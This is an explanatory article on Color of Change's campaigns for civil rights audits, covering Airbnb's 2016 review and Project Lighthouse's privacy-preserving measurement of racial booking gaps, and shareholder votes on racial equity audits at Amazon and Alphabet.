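# Color of Change and the push for civil rights audits at Airbnb, Amazon and Google

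## What a civil rights audit is, and how Airbnb came to have one (2014 to 2019)

A civil rights audit is a review, usually by an outside lawyer or law firm, of whether a company's policies, practices or products discriminate or undermine civil rights. The first in the technology industry began in 2016 at Airbnb, an online marketplace where people rent out homes and rooms for short stays. Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, had campaigned against discrimination on Airbnb and later pressed Amazon and Google to accept the same kind of review and publish the results.

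Color of Change began online. Its then president told Congress that it was the largest online racial justice organisation in the country (*Testimony of Rashad Robinson, President of Color Of Change*, 2021). In its campaigns, members sign a petition letter to a company's leaders and often send in their own experiences. The organisation also asks to meet the executives, and continues to criticise the company publicly during the private talks.

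### The parts of an audit

"Audit" has no fixed definition in this field, as the accounting firm KPMG notes in *What to know about civil rights audits*. People tend to call a review that centres on race a racial equity audit, though that term and "civil rights audit" often mean the same thing. The fullest attempt at a common standard is *Civil Rights Audit Standards* (2024) from PolicyLink, a research and advocacy institute, developed by a committee drawn from auditors, companies, investors, unions and civil rights groups. Under PolicyLink's definition, an audit goes beyond the hiring, promotion and pay covered by an ordinary employment compliance review. It also covers what the company sells, how the company affects communities, and whether it has the staff and systems to catch discrimination. The auditor does not rule on whether the company broke the law; a suspected violation goes to a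 separate investigation.

The company commissions and pays for the audit. CtW, a union-backed investor group, and SEIU, a service workers' union, collected estimates ranging from five figures for a targeted review of several months to $1 million for a comprehensive year-long one. As the client, the company has a large say in what the auditor examines. Under PolicyLink's standards, the company should agree on the scope early with whoever demanded the audit, and the auditor should explain in writing any decision to keep the review narrow.

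An auditor's access to information depends on the company. Laura Murphy, the civil rights advocate who led Airbnb's audit, published a guide to civil rights audits in 2021. In it, she asked executives to give auditors total access to information and to publish both the findings and the company's planned response, according to Axios in *"Racial audit" playbook pushed on companies with lacking practices* (2021). Companies have no obligation to follow the guide. *Big Tech Civil Rights Audits Should Be Mandated By Law* (Baik and Sridharan, 2022) cites a Washington Post report that Facebook never showed its auditors internal research from 2019 on how hate speech disproportionately affected minorities.

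Follow-up is the weakest part of a civil rights audit. PolicyLink asks for board oversight and regular repeat audits, but no outside body can compel a company to follow an auditor's recommendations. No general law requires a civil rights audit or sets a standard for one. Baik and Sridharan wanted Congress or another legislature to change that, using financial audits as the model, but the 2024 standards remain voluntary.

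### The evidence against Airbnb

Airbnb's original design let hosts accept or refuse individual guests, a choice that a hotel clerk does not have. When a guest sent a request, the host saw the guest's name and often a photograph before deciding.

*Digital Discrimination*, a January 2014 Harvard Business School paper by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Luca, compared the prices that Black and non-Black hosts charged on Airbnb. Edelman and Luca took a snapshot of New York City listings from July 2012 and paid online workers to classify each host's race from the profile picture and rate the apartment from its photos. Non-Black hosts asked about $144 a night on average, and Black hosts asked about $107. A good part of that difference came from location and the properties themselves, but non-Black hosts still charged roughly 12 percent more for an equivalent rental after Edelman and Luca controlled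 for what a guest could see on the site. These are asking prices. Airbnb would not share its data, so Edelman and Luca could not determine how often guests booked the rooms.

The study that damaged Airbnb, *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017), tested how hosts treated guests. In July 2015 the researchers set up twenty guest accounts that had no pictures and differed only in name. Ten had names distinctive of Black Americans and ten had names distinctive of white Americans. The researchers sent one message to each of about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, D.C., inquiring about a weekend roughly eight weeks away that the host had listed as available. They chose at random which account wrote to each host. Hosts said yes to about 50 percent of the inquiries under white names and about 42 percent of those under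 Black names. The gap was eight percentage points, or about 16 percent in relative terms, and campaigners and journalists repeated the relative figure.

The gap held for cheap and expensive listings, whether or not the host shared the home with the guest, and for both Black and white hosts, with some sign that Black women were an exception. It shrank sharply among the 29 percent of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest. Edelman and colleagues took this to mean that a subset of hosts was responsible for the discrimination, although the difference was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. They also conceded that distinctively Black names can suggest lower social class, so the experiment cannot fully separate race from class. They had hoped for about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts. They pointed out that government agencies had run tests like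 this in offline markets since 1955, and that somebody could run them regularly online, probably more cheaply.

Guests were describing the same experience on Twitter under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. *Belong Anywhere?*, a commentary on Airbnb's reforms, names Quirtina Crittenden as the hashtag's creator. After she shortened her first name to Tina and replaced her portrait with a cityscape, she found that she could book rooms that hosts had previously refused her. Others wrote that a host had told them the dates were taken and then offered the same dates to a white friend.

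It was unclear whether any of this was illegal. *Can civil-rights law stop racial discrimination on AirBnb?* (Leong and Belzer, 2016) reviews the laws that might apply. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination in hotels but exempts a person renting fewer than five rooms in their own home. The federal ban on discrimination in contracting requires proof of intent, which is hard to get from one online refusal. The Fair Housing Act looked more promising, but its application to Airbnb was also unsettled. Because a refused guest had no sure remedy in court, a voluntary audit mattered more at Airbnb than it would have at a hotel chain.

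### Murphy's review

By the end of May 2016 Airbnb was under pressure over racial discrimination on its platform. Fortune's *Airbnb bans racist host just as new ad campaign launches* (2016) described an advertisement about racist refusals, made by ShareBetter, a group that a hotel workers' union reportedly funded. It also described Airbnb's ban of a North Carolina host who had sent racist insults to a Black guest. That month the Boston affiliate of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a national civil rights group, asked the federal housing department to investigate, according to the committee's *Inquiry Follows Growing Evidence of Racial Discrimination Experienced By Minority Airbnb Users* (2016).

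Airbnb approached Murphy in late May and announced her review on 2 June. She had previously led the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington legislative office. Airbnb hired her to do the review, as Aarti Shahani reported for NPR in *Airbnb Agrees To Make Reforms After Allegations Of Discrimination*. She delivered her findings on 8 September 2016 in *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion*.

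Murphy led the review with a working group of Airbnb staff from eighteen departments, and in her summary she credited that group with producing the report. Outside advisers included the former US attorney general Eric Holder and the civil rights lawyer John Relman. The review was less independent than the kind of examination PolicyLink later described. The report was closer to a joint plan, with reforms that Airbnb had already agreed to make. Murphy wrote that the company's own research generally confirmed that minorities had more trouble booking than others, but she gave no figures for the size of the gap, so nobody outside Airbnb could use the report as a baseline.

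The reform that drew the most notice was a pledge to treat others "with respect, and without judgment or bias", whatever their race, religion, sex or other listed characteristic. From 1 November 2016 every user had to agree to it, and Airbnb would bar anyone who declined. A new nondiscrimination policy set out the detailed rules. Murphy recalled in the Leadership Conference's podcast *What are our Civil Rights on the Internet?* (2021) that the pledge was the idea of Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. The pledge screens out people who object openly, but a host who meant to go on refusing Black guests could still click "agree".

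Instant Book, by contrast, let guests book without the host's individual approval. The host set objective conditions in advance, and any guest who met them got the reservation. Airbnb aimed for one million such listings by January 2017.

Murphy disagreed with some advocates, who had asked Airbnb to remove guest photos from profiles. She concluded that guests should not have to hide behind anonymity, and that photos help build relationships and improve security. Instead, Airbnb would experiment with making photos smaller or less prominent and would display trip details, reviews and verified identification more prominently, on the theory that people judge by whatever is most noticeable.

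Another change addressed the complaint that rooms were "taken" for one guest and free for another. If a host refused a request by saying the place was unavailable, Airbnb would automatically block those dates for later requests, so a host who lied could not rent the place to someone else then. Murphy promised the feature for the first half of 2017. As she described it, the block applied only when a host gave that reason.

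Airbnb also set up a permanent team of engineers, data scientists, researchers and designers to run tests, examine algorithms and adjust the site. According to Shahani, the team had about a dozen engineers. Murphy knew of no other technology company with such a team. Through Open Doors, Airbnb promised to find another place to stay for any guest left without one because of discrimination.

### What Color of Change did

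In a December 2022 statement, which *Black Enterprise* printed as *Color Of Change Responds To Airbnb's Project Lighthouse Report*, Robinson spoke of "securing Airbnb's initial racial equity audit in 2016". The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021) similarly reported that Color of Change had "successfully advocated" for the audit.

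The documents from 2016 support a more modest claim. Robinson told Shahani that September that he had flown out to meet Airbnb about four months earlier, which was around the time the company approached Murphy. He said Airbnb dismissed him at first, and then the hashtag spread and Color of Change launched a petition. The petition, *Tell Airbnb to keep racism out of their business model*, asks Airbnb to let guests with verified identities withhold their full names and photos, permanently remove hosts who discriminate, and require hosts to complete anti-racism education before they can list, but it does not ask for an audit.

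Murphy attributed the review to an outcry from hosts and guests, and in 2021 she again traced it to user complaints. Her report lists sixteen organisations that Airbnb officials met during the review, including Color of Change, the NAACP, the National Urban League and the Lawyers' Committee. Color of Change wrote in 2019, in *Progress Report Shows Airbnb is a Model for Big Tech Collaboration*, that it had "collaborated" on the 2016 report. It was clearly one of the groups that made the problem hard to ignore, and it may have asked for an audit in private, but the public record does not show that it did more than anyone else to bring the audit about.

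Airbnb's audit came before Facebook's, which Murphy also led and which ran from 2018 to 2020. Later campaigns, including the one Color of Change (2022) directed at Google, cited the Facebook audit as their model.

### The photo change and the 2019 review

In October 2018 Airbnb went further on photos than Murphy had recommended. Hosts would now receive a guest's photo only after accepting the request. If a host then cancelled, the guest could report it as possible discrimination. This met part of the petition's first demand, two years late. However, the change did not cover names, and Edelman and colleagues had found their gap using names alone.

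Airbnb's *Three Year Review* (2019), with a foreword by Murphy, gave the first general account of the reforms' results. Nearly 70 percent of more than six million listings now offered Instant Book, far above the original target. Thousands of hosts had taken the anti-bias training, but it was voluntary, so the petition's demand for compulsory education remained unmet. Open Doors had done poorly. Guests accepted 512 of the 6,045 offers of help Airbnb made between October 2016 and March 2019, about one in twelve, partly because many had already found somewhere else by the time Airbnb reached them. The review does not mention the calendar block, which was due in 2017.

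From 2016 to 2020, 1.3 million people declined the pledge and lost access to the site, according to Bove (2022) in *Your ability to successfully book an Airbnb has a lot to do...*. Murphy put the total at 1.4 million in late 2021. A December 2022 figure of 2.5 million covers everyone Airbnb had refused or banned under its antidiscrimination rules. These figures do not show how many of those people were hosts, or whether the hosts who stayed treated Black guests any better. The 2019 review did not include booking rates by race, which could have answered the second question.

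Color of Change praised the review but noted that it did not cover how Airbnb dealt with the police when neighbours or hosts called them on Black guests, how guests fared once they arrived, or the company's part in gentrification.

### The case for matched pairs

Kristen Clarke, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, called the 2018 photo change "overdue" and said Airbnb should also test its hosts, starting with those who rent out many units. In a matched-pair test, two applicants who are alike in every relevant respect except race request the same booking from the same host. If the host turns away the Black applicant and accepts the white one, the tester has evidence of discrimination by that host.

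Clarke argued that a complaints system puts the burden on guests. Even a well-staffed one starts only when a guest reports something, and a guest who is told "sorry, it's booked" may never learn that the next person got the room. Testing finds such cases without relying on a guest's report, and civil rights groups had long used it in housing, credit and employment. The Harvard experiment sent each host only one message, so it measured a pattern across thousands of hosts but could not identify which of them discriminated.

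Airbnb did not respond to the proposal in its 2019 review, and neither did Murphy in her foreword. Instead, the company launched Project Lighthouse in 2020, a system for measurement across the whole platform.

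## How Airbnb measures racial gaps in bookings (2020 to 2026)

Airbnb needed data on race to find out whether Black guests had more trouble booking than white guests. But an employee could misuse a list of customers labelled by race, or a hacker could steal it and target the people on it. Airbnb designed Project Lighthouse to measure racial gaps in bookings without keeping such a list.

The evidence for Color of Change's role is stronger for this project than for the 2016 audit. In a December 2022 update, Airbnb wrote that it had developed the project in partnership with Color of Change, with input from other civil rights and privacy groups. Airbnb also names the organisation as its partner on a help page. In his statement for the update, Robinson went further and said that Color of Change had "negotiated" the project. Neither he nor Airbnb described the terms in the update.

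Airbnb developed the method itself. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and all nine authors belonged to Airbnb's anti-discrimination team. Their outside reviewers included Latanya Sweeney of Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil and staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Color of Change is not among the reviewers they thank.

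### From booking records to a racial gap

Lighthouse measures perceived race, meaning the race an observer assigns to a user from a first name and photograph. Basu and colleagues chose this measure because discrimination generally follows from how one person perceives another, and a guest's self-reported race might differ from what hosts assume.

An Airbnb data scientist first uses booking records to draw up a table of US guests, showing how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and how many they rejected. Even with the account numbers deleted, anyone with access to Airbnb's ordinary records could identify a guest whose pair of counts was unique, such as the only guest with one acceptance and two rejections.

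Airbnb therefore makes the table k-anonymous. A k-anonymous table has no names or account numbers, and each row shares its remaining details with at least k − 1 other rows, so nobody can narrow a person down to fewer than k rows. Basu and colleagues give an example with five guests and k = 2. Guests 3 and 4 already have the same counts. Guests 1 and 2 have one acceptance each, but one has one rejection and the other has two, so the system gives both the average, 1.5 rejections. Guest 5 has eleven acceptances and resembles no other guest, so the system drops that row.

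| Guest | Acceptances and rejections | After k-anonymity | Partner's label | Label Airbnb keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 | white | white |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.5 | white | Black |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | white | white |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11 and 1 | dropped | none | none |

An outside research partner then labels each guest's perceived race. To prepare the data, Airbnb gives each remaining row a random number and discards the link between that number and the guest's account. It puts the random numbers, first names and profile photos into a separate file, encrypted so that only the partner can open it. The partner's staff, who work under a confidentiality agreement, assign a perceived race based on each name and photo. Airbnb required people to do this work because its team thought that software for judging race from faces needed more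 scrutiny, and found that a common method of guessing race from surname and location was not accurate enough. The partner sends back only the random numbers and the labels, in a file that only Airbnb's anti-discrimination team can open.

A k-anonymous table can still reveal a guest's race label. In the example, the partner labels both guest 1 and guest 2 as white, so someone who knew guest 1's booking history could find the matching pair of rows and learn the label without knowing which row was guest 1's. To prevent this, Airbnb also makes the table p-sensitive, which means that every group of matching rows must contain at least p different values for race. With p = 2, the system picks one of the two rows at random and changes its label. That is why guest 2 appears as Black in the last column. In simulations with k at 5 or more, fewer than 1 percent of rows were usually in groups that needed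 such a change.

Finally, the system removes the random numbers and deletes the files it exchanged with the partner. The team compares acceptance rates between the racial groups, and the finished table is set to be deleted automatically after 30 days.

### The cost of anonymity

Blurring the data makes the measurement less accurate. In the five-guest example, hosts accepted 74 percent of all requests, but after the system drops guest 5 the figure is 55 percent. A large dataset suffers far less. To find out how much less, Basu and colleagues simulated experiments in which half of Airbnb's hosts receive a new feature meant to narrow the gap between two groups of guests. They ran at least 1,000 simulations for each combination of k, sample size and effect size, and each time fitted a regression of the form

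accepted ~ a × feature + b × group + c × (feature × group)

where c is the feature's effect on the gap. Setting k at 5 or 10 raised the minimum detectable effect, the smallest change that an experiment would pick up at least 80 percent of the time, by up to 20 percent. Airbnb can make up for the lost sensitivity by running its experiments longer.

Anonymizing the data also made the estimates slightly understate the effect of a reform. In simulations with 400,000 requests, a feature that truly narrowed the gap by one percentage point appeared on average to narrow it by 0.97 points with k = 5 and by 0.89 points with k = 100. The team judged k = 5 and p = 2 good enough for its purposes.

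Some privacy risks remained. Someone at the research partner could match profile photos against public ones, an attack that Basu and colleagues rated as highly likely but that would expose only some users. They thought it unlikely that a rogue member of Airbnb's team would alter the code to keep the link between accounts and random numbers, but this would expose everyone in the dataset.

By October 2025 Airbnb was using the system to examine more than bookings, and had replaced the custom simulation it built for each question with scores from 0 to 1. The scores, described in *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025), compare each column of data before and after anonymisation. In the five-guest example, the correlation score is 1.00 for acceptances and 0.58 for rejections, which the averaging had altered. Analysts can set a minimum score for a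 study and use the scores to avoid holding more detail than the study needs, which Bloomston and colleagues call "quantitative data minimization".

### The results for 2021 and 2023

Airbnb published its first Lighthouse figures in the December 2022 update, using a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made during 2021. The update reported the booking success rate, which is how often a guest who clicks "Reserve" gets a confirmed stay. Unlike the acceptance rate in the technical paper, this rate includes Instant Book reservations, which need no host approval. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added the rates for 2023. The failure rates and ratios below are calculated from Airbnb's figures.

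| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Failure rate, guests perceived as Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Failure rate, guests perceived as white | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Black failure rate divided by white failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

For every 1,000 attempts to book, Black guests had 27 more failures than white guests in 2021 and 14 more in 2023. Airbnb wrote that the gap had been "nearly cut in half", which is correct in percentage points. The relative gap narrowed much less. A Black guest's attempt was 46 percent more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021 and 37 percent more likely in 2023.

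The two calculations give different results because booking became easier for everyone. White guests' failure rate fell by 36 percent. If Black guests' failure rate had fallen by the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.7 points. By this calculation, roughly three quarters of the narrowing came from the general improvement, and the rest came from Black guests' failure rate falling by a larger proportion. The general improvement helps travellers get rooms, but it is weak evidence that hosts were treating Black and white guests more alike.

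Airbnb has published two different success rates for Latino guests in 2021. The web version of the 2022 update gives 94.4 percent, while the chart in the 2024 report gives 93.4 percent. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. At 94.4 percent, Latino guests would have been 3.0 points ahead of Black guests, yet the 2022 update describes the 2.7-point gap between Black and white guests as the widest. Bove also reported 93.4 percent for both Latino and Asian guests at the time, and Entrepreneur, a business magazine, also gave the two groups the same rate. By 2023, the rates for Asian guests, Latino guests and guests whose perceived race was other or unknown were all 95.7 or 95.8 percent.

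### Which changes helped

In 2018, Airbnb decided to hide a guest's photo until the host accepts the booking. According to the 2022 update, this narrowed the gap between Black and white guests by less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth of the gap at that time, and had no statistically significant effect on other groups. Hosts could still see guests' names. Entrepreneur reported in its coverage of the 2022 figures that Airbnb was running a test in Oregon in which hosts saw only a guest's initials until the booking was confirmed. The 2024 report gives no result for that test.

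The two figures for the photo change also imply that the gap before it was about 2.5 points or less, no bigger than the 2021 gap of 2.7 points. The 2022 update gives no rates for earlier years, and the samples may differ, so it is unclear whether the gap had widened again.

Other changes addressed disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face burdens one racial group more than another. For example, some hosts allow Instant Book only for guests whose previous hosts all recommended them. Bove reported that Black guests tended to have newer profiles and fewer reviews, so they were less likely to use it. In November 2022 Airbnb loosened its definition of a good track record, and estimated that at least 5 million more people would be able to use Instant Book. It also made it easier for people travelling with the person who booked to receive their own reviews, since guests with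 reviews have more success booking.

A third group of changes concerned hosts' replies. Airbnb made pending requests more prominent, and fewer went unanswered. It also asked hosts for more specific reasons when they declined a guest. Prompting hosts to answer would help guests of every race, which fits the rise for all groups in the 2023 figures. Airbnb credits these changes and other, unnamed factors for the rise, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

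### What the booking success rate leaves out

The 1.4-point gap of 2023 and the eight-point gap in the Harvard experiment measure different things, so the smaller figure doesn't show that discrimination has fallen by more than 80 percent. The Harvard accounts differed only in name, so the researchers could attribute the gap to the names. Lighthouse follows real guests, who differ in their reviews and in the homes they choose, and some of its gap may reflect those differences. It may also miss discrimination that guests have learned to avoid. If a Black traveller books only through Instant Book after several refusals, each of those bookings counts as a success.

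Instant Book also makes the overall gap smaller than the gap among requests that hosts can refuse. Most reservations go through it, according to the 2022 update. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of attempts by both Black and white guests use Instant Book and that all of them succeed. To produce the overall rates for 2021, hosts would have to approve 78.5 percent of Black guests' remaining requests and about 85 percent of white guests', a gap of nearly seven points. If Instant Book's share then rose to 70 percent, Black guests would be better off and the overall gap would fall from 2.7 points to 2.0, even if hosts discriminated as much as before.

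In calculating the rate, Airbnb counts a booking as successful once it is confirmed, even if the host then sees the guest's photo and cancels. The 2024 report describes stricter penalties for some cancellations but gives no cancellation rates by race.

The rate also does not cover anything that happens before a guest clicks "Reserve", including which homes the search shows. Gold argues in *Redliking*, a 2021 law review article, that when listings are ranked partly by how users have engaged with them, users' bias can make minority hosts less visible. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) describes a new AI search that takes requests in ordinary language, along with AI-written summaries of listings. Airbnb also uses AI to flag risky bookings, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026). The published rate covers only "eligible"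 guests, but the 2024 report does not define that term, so it is unclear whether the rate would include a guest blocked by this screening.

Airbnb's 2022 and 2024 updates also omit hosts' earnings. Gold cites the New York price gap that Edelman and Luca found, as well as a study of Oakland and Berkeley, California, in which Asian hosts earned 20 percent less than white hosts. The research partner can label hosts as well as guests, but the updates give rates only for guests.

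All of these figures come from Airbnb, which chooses the measure, draws the sample and decides when to publish. Outside experts reviewed the paper on the method, but Airbnb did not present either set of results as independently verified. Deleting each table after 30 days protects guests, but it also means that an outsider could not check the 2021 data without repeating the whole process. Murphy, who praised the company in her introduction to the 2024 report, had been a senior adviser on its anti-discrimination work. Still, Airbnb published a gap that brought it bad headlines, and the 2021 figures gave the public the baseline that Murphy's 2016 report had lacked. Matched-pair tests like those Clarke proposed would provide a check that does not depend on Airbnb.

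### The Atlanta lawsuit

On 29 May 2026 Sharonda Stewart, a Black woman, sued Airbnb and several people connected with a house in Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, over a request she made in June 2024 (Atlanta Black Star, 2026). She alleges that the hosts were cordial until they learned through "specifically race-based questions" that she was Black, then stopped responding and denied her request. The listing advertised a "Peaceful white neighborhood". Stewart says she reported the wording to Airbnb, which left the listing up. Airbnb told reporters that it had removed the host and that discrimination had no place on its platform.

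In WSB-TV's *Woman sues Airbnb, alleging she was denied Dunwoody rental* (2026), Stewart said that an automated message had asked her to introduce herself, and that she replied with the name of her company, whose logo features a Black woman. She said the hosts "let the clock run down".

If Stewart's account is accurate, Lighthouse would record at most one failed booking, the same as if a host had forgotten to reply. The rate would not reflect the questions or the wording of the listing. The research partner might not classify Stewart as Black, because it sees only a first name and a photo, whereas these hosts allegedly learned her race from the conversation.

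### After the 2024 report

In September 2026, Airbnb's web page on the project, *2024 update* (2024), still listed the December 2024 report as the latest. The newest public rates therefore cover bookings from 2023, before Stewart's request and the new AI search.

Airbnb did not name Color of Change as a partner in its 2024 report. In 2022 it had listed the group among eight organisations that informed its work, and Color of Change had promised to keep working with the company in the statement printed by Black Enterprise. In the 2024 report, Airbnb gave four examples of groups with which it would continue to work closely: Asian Americans Advancing Justice, the League of United Latin American Citizens, the NAACP and the National Action Network. Three other organisations from the 2022 list are also missing. Neither Airbnb nor Color of Change appears to have explained the omission publicly.

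## The demand for audits at Amazon and Google, and the case for including algorithms (2020 to 2022)

Shareholders of Amazon and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted on proposals for an audit. Investors filed the proposals, and Color of Change campaigned alongside them. The lead filer at Amazon was the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund whose trustee is the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. At Alphabet, it was the Nathan Cummings Foundation, a family foundation. Open MIC's *Alphabet Shareholders File Proposal for Racial Equity Audit, Activists and Employees Endorse* (2021) lists Color of Change as an endorser of the Alphabet proposal. Open MIC, a non-profit that helps investors put pressure on technology companies, worked on the proposal's text.

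### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, sets the rules. In these years an investor could file with as little as $2,000 of stock if it had held the shares long enough. The company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting, along with the board's advice on how to vote. At both Amazon and Alphabet, the board did not have to follow the result of the vote.

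A company that wants to exclude a proposal can ask the SEC's staff for "no-action relief", an assurance that they will not recommend enforcement if it does. It must give a reason that the rules recognise. Amazon argued that the audit proposal concerned its ordinary business because the fund had not singled out any practice, so a broad survey would cover many day-to-day matters that raised no significant policy issue. The SEC did not accept this argument, according to Governance Intelligence's *Amazon faces ‘racial equity audit’ proposal* (2021). Amazon also tried to exclude four other proposals as duplicates of the audit proposal, but the SEC agreed about only one.

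A board can ignore an advisory vote, but the shareholders who cast it also elect the directors. In 2022 the New York fund published guidelines under which it would withhold support from boards that refused to act on majority-backed proposals, according to Responsible Investor's *New York State set to withhold support for boards refusing to act*. A proposal that wins 44 percent falls short of a majority, but its filers can resubmit it the next year and would need only a small shift in votes.

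Amazon's directors faced this kind of pressure in April 2022, when DiNapoli and two other public officials began urging shareholders to vote against key directors over their oversight of the workforce. At the annual meeting in May, about 22 percent of the votes cast went against Judith McGrath, who chaired the board committee responsible for that oversight, while every other director had less than 7 percent opposed. The New York City Comptroller's *In a Stinging Rebuke, Amazon Shareholders Vote 27% of Outside Shares* (2022) puts the opposition among outside shareholders at an estimated 27 percent. Amazon had agreed to an audit before the meeting, so the vote cannot explain that decision, but it does show that directors risk losing votes when large investors are unhappy.

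### Amazon's vote in 2021

The fund asked Amazon's board to commission a racial equity audit of the company's effects on civil rights, equity, diversity and inclusion, and to publish a report. The full text appears in *Civil Rights, Equity, Diversity and Inclusion Audit*, from ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors. The proposal let the board decide whether an independent third party would do the work, which was a large concession because the proposal was about outside scrutiny.

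Many of the fund's reasons for an audit concerned workers. Amazon had fired a Black warehouse worker after he led a walkout over safety, and its general counsel had described him as "not smart or articulate". The fund also cited low pay and dangerous conditions in warehouses with disproportionately Black and Latino staff. It also pointed to air pollution from warehouses in nonwhite neighbourhoods, the sale of products that promote hatred, Amazon's facial recognition software, and Neighbors, an app on which owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras and other residents share crime alerts.

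Amazon's board replied that it had "initiated numerous programs" which it believed "fully address the objectives of this proposal", as quoted in Governance Intelligence's *Amazon sees significant support for racial equity audit proposal* (2021). DiNapoli's office answered in the New York State Comptroller's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2021) that a company that reviews itself can reinforce its unconscious biases, and that Amazon had not explained how it would judge whether its programmes worked.

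Shareholders voted on 26 May 2021, and the proposal received 44 percent of the votes cast, the most of the eleven shareholder proposals on the ballot. A similar proposal at the bank JPMorgan Chase received 39.8 percent that spring. According to Axios, 2021 was the first year in which investors brought racial audit proposals to shareholder meetings, and Amazon was one of twelve companies that faced them.

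DiNapoli said the proposal would have passed without the shares of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then chief executive. Bezos held 70.6 million shares, or 14 percent of the company. The calculation below uses the vote count in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2021) and assumes that Bezos voted all his shares against the proposal.

| | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes cast | 158.9 million | 200.7 million | 44.2% |
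| Without Bezos's shares | 158.9 million | 130.1 million | 55.0% |

Shareholders voted only about 71 percent of Amazon's shares for or against the proposal, so Bezos's 14 percent of the company amounted to nearly 20 percent of the vote. If every share had been voted and the overall result had still been 44.2 percent, support among the other shareholders would have been about 51 percent, a narrow majority, so DiNapoli's claim holds either way.

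### Why there was no Amazon vote in 2022

The fund filed again for 2022, joined by the mutual fund company Praxis, several Catholic sisters' groups and a small foundation. Amazon printed the proposal as Item 18 of its proxy statement and advised shareholders to reject it. By then the company had committed to its own audit, limited to racial disparities among its nearly one million US hourly employees. Amazon's *Recommendation of the Board of Directors on Item 18* called a separate audit of the wider issues "unnecessary".

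On 20 April DiNapoli announced a deal with Amazon and said the fund would withdraw the proposal, according to Reuters' *New York pension leader says reaches deal on civil rights review* (2022). Shareholders therefore never voted on it, and Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2022) does not list it among the voting results. The 44 percent sometimes quoted for the 2022 proposal is the previous year's result.

The filers praised Amazon for listening, but Jade Magnus Ogunnaike, a senior campaign director at Color of Change, called Amazon's plan "a smokescreen" in an email to supporters. Ogunnaike demanded an audit that also covered products, executive decisions, contracts with law enforcement and the effect of warehouses on Black neighbourhoods. The filers, too, had asked for a company-wide audit, but they accepted a narrower one.

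Other investors continued to press Amazon about its products. In 2021, 34 percent of votes cast supported a proposal, aimed at facial recognition, for a report on how customers used certain technologies. In May 2022, after Amazon had announced its workforce audit, a proposal with the same title received 41 percent.

### The call for an audit at Google

Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied the social harms of the company's technology. Gebru was known for a 2018 study which found that some facial recognition products did poorly at categorising people with darker skin. She left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that the company saw as critical of its AI. Google's executives say she resigned, but she and her colleagues say the company fired her. Mitchell was gone soon afterwards.

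Color of Change wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other executives on 19 April 2021 to ask for a public, independent racial equity audit. The group wrote that Black employees at Google faced retaliation for pointing out discriminatory products, and cited an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation that tests technology, into the words Google let advertisers use to find YouTube videos. Robinson said he had asked to meet Pichai and been turned down, according to BusinessLIVE's *Color of Change urges Google to undergo racial equity audit* (2021). Google welcomed the group's "feedback" but did not say whether it would agree to an audit. In June, Democratic senators made the same request.

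That month Color of Change also published "Beyond the Statement: Tech", a framework for the whole industry. The title refers to the statements of support for racial justice that companies had issued after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. TPInsights' *The Pursuit of Racial Justice Through Tech Policy* lists its six demands:

- more transparency, including public racial equity audits and an end to non-disclosure agreements that silence employees
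- testing of products for discrimination
- recruitment and support of a diverse workforce
- civil rights staff with real authority inside the company
- accountability for decision-makers, for example through anti-discrimination goals in performance reviews
- an end to business that supports police and mass incarceration

Product testing is a separate demand from the audit, and a company would still need to do it after the audit was over. Robinson has compared an audit to a doctor's appointment. Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, quotes him as saying, "A checkup doesn't mean you're going to be healthier."

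### The Alphabet vote

The Nathan Cummings Foundation filed its proposal in November 2021. The proposal, included in Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022), called for "a third-party, independent racial equity audit" of Alphabet's adverse impacts on Black, Indigenous and other communities of color. Civil rights groups, employees, temporary staff and contractors would have a say in what the auditor examined. The proposal was stricter about independence than the one at Amazon and gave much more space to AI.

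Alphabet's board replied that the company had already set hiring goals, appointed a head of civil rights and launched 80 projects since 2020 to make its products work better for everyone, including a phone camera adjusted for darker skin. The company had also retained Debo Adegbile, a civil rights lawyer at WilmerHale, to advise on its work. The board did not think an audit would give shareholders "substantial additional information".

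On 1 June 2022 the proposal received 22.4 percent of the vote. Color of Change's *Racial Equity Audit* nevertheless states that "the majority of Google's shareholders" supported an audit. Open MIC's *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit* puts support at 64.3 percent, excluding the votes of current directors and officers.

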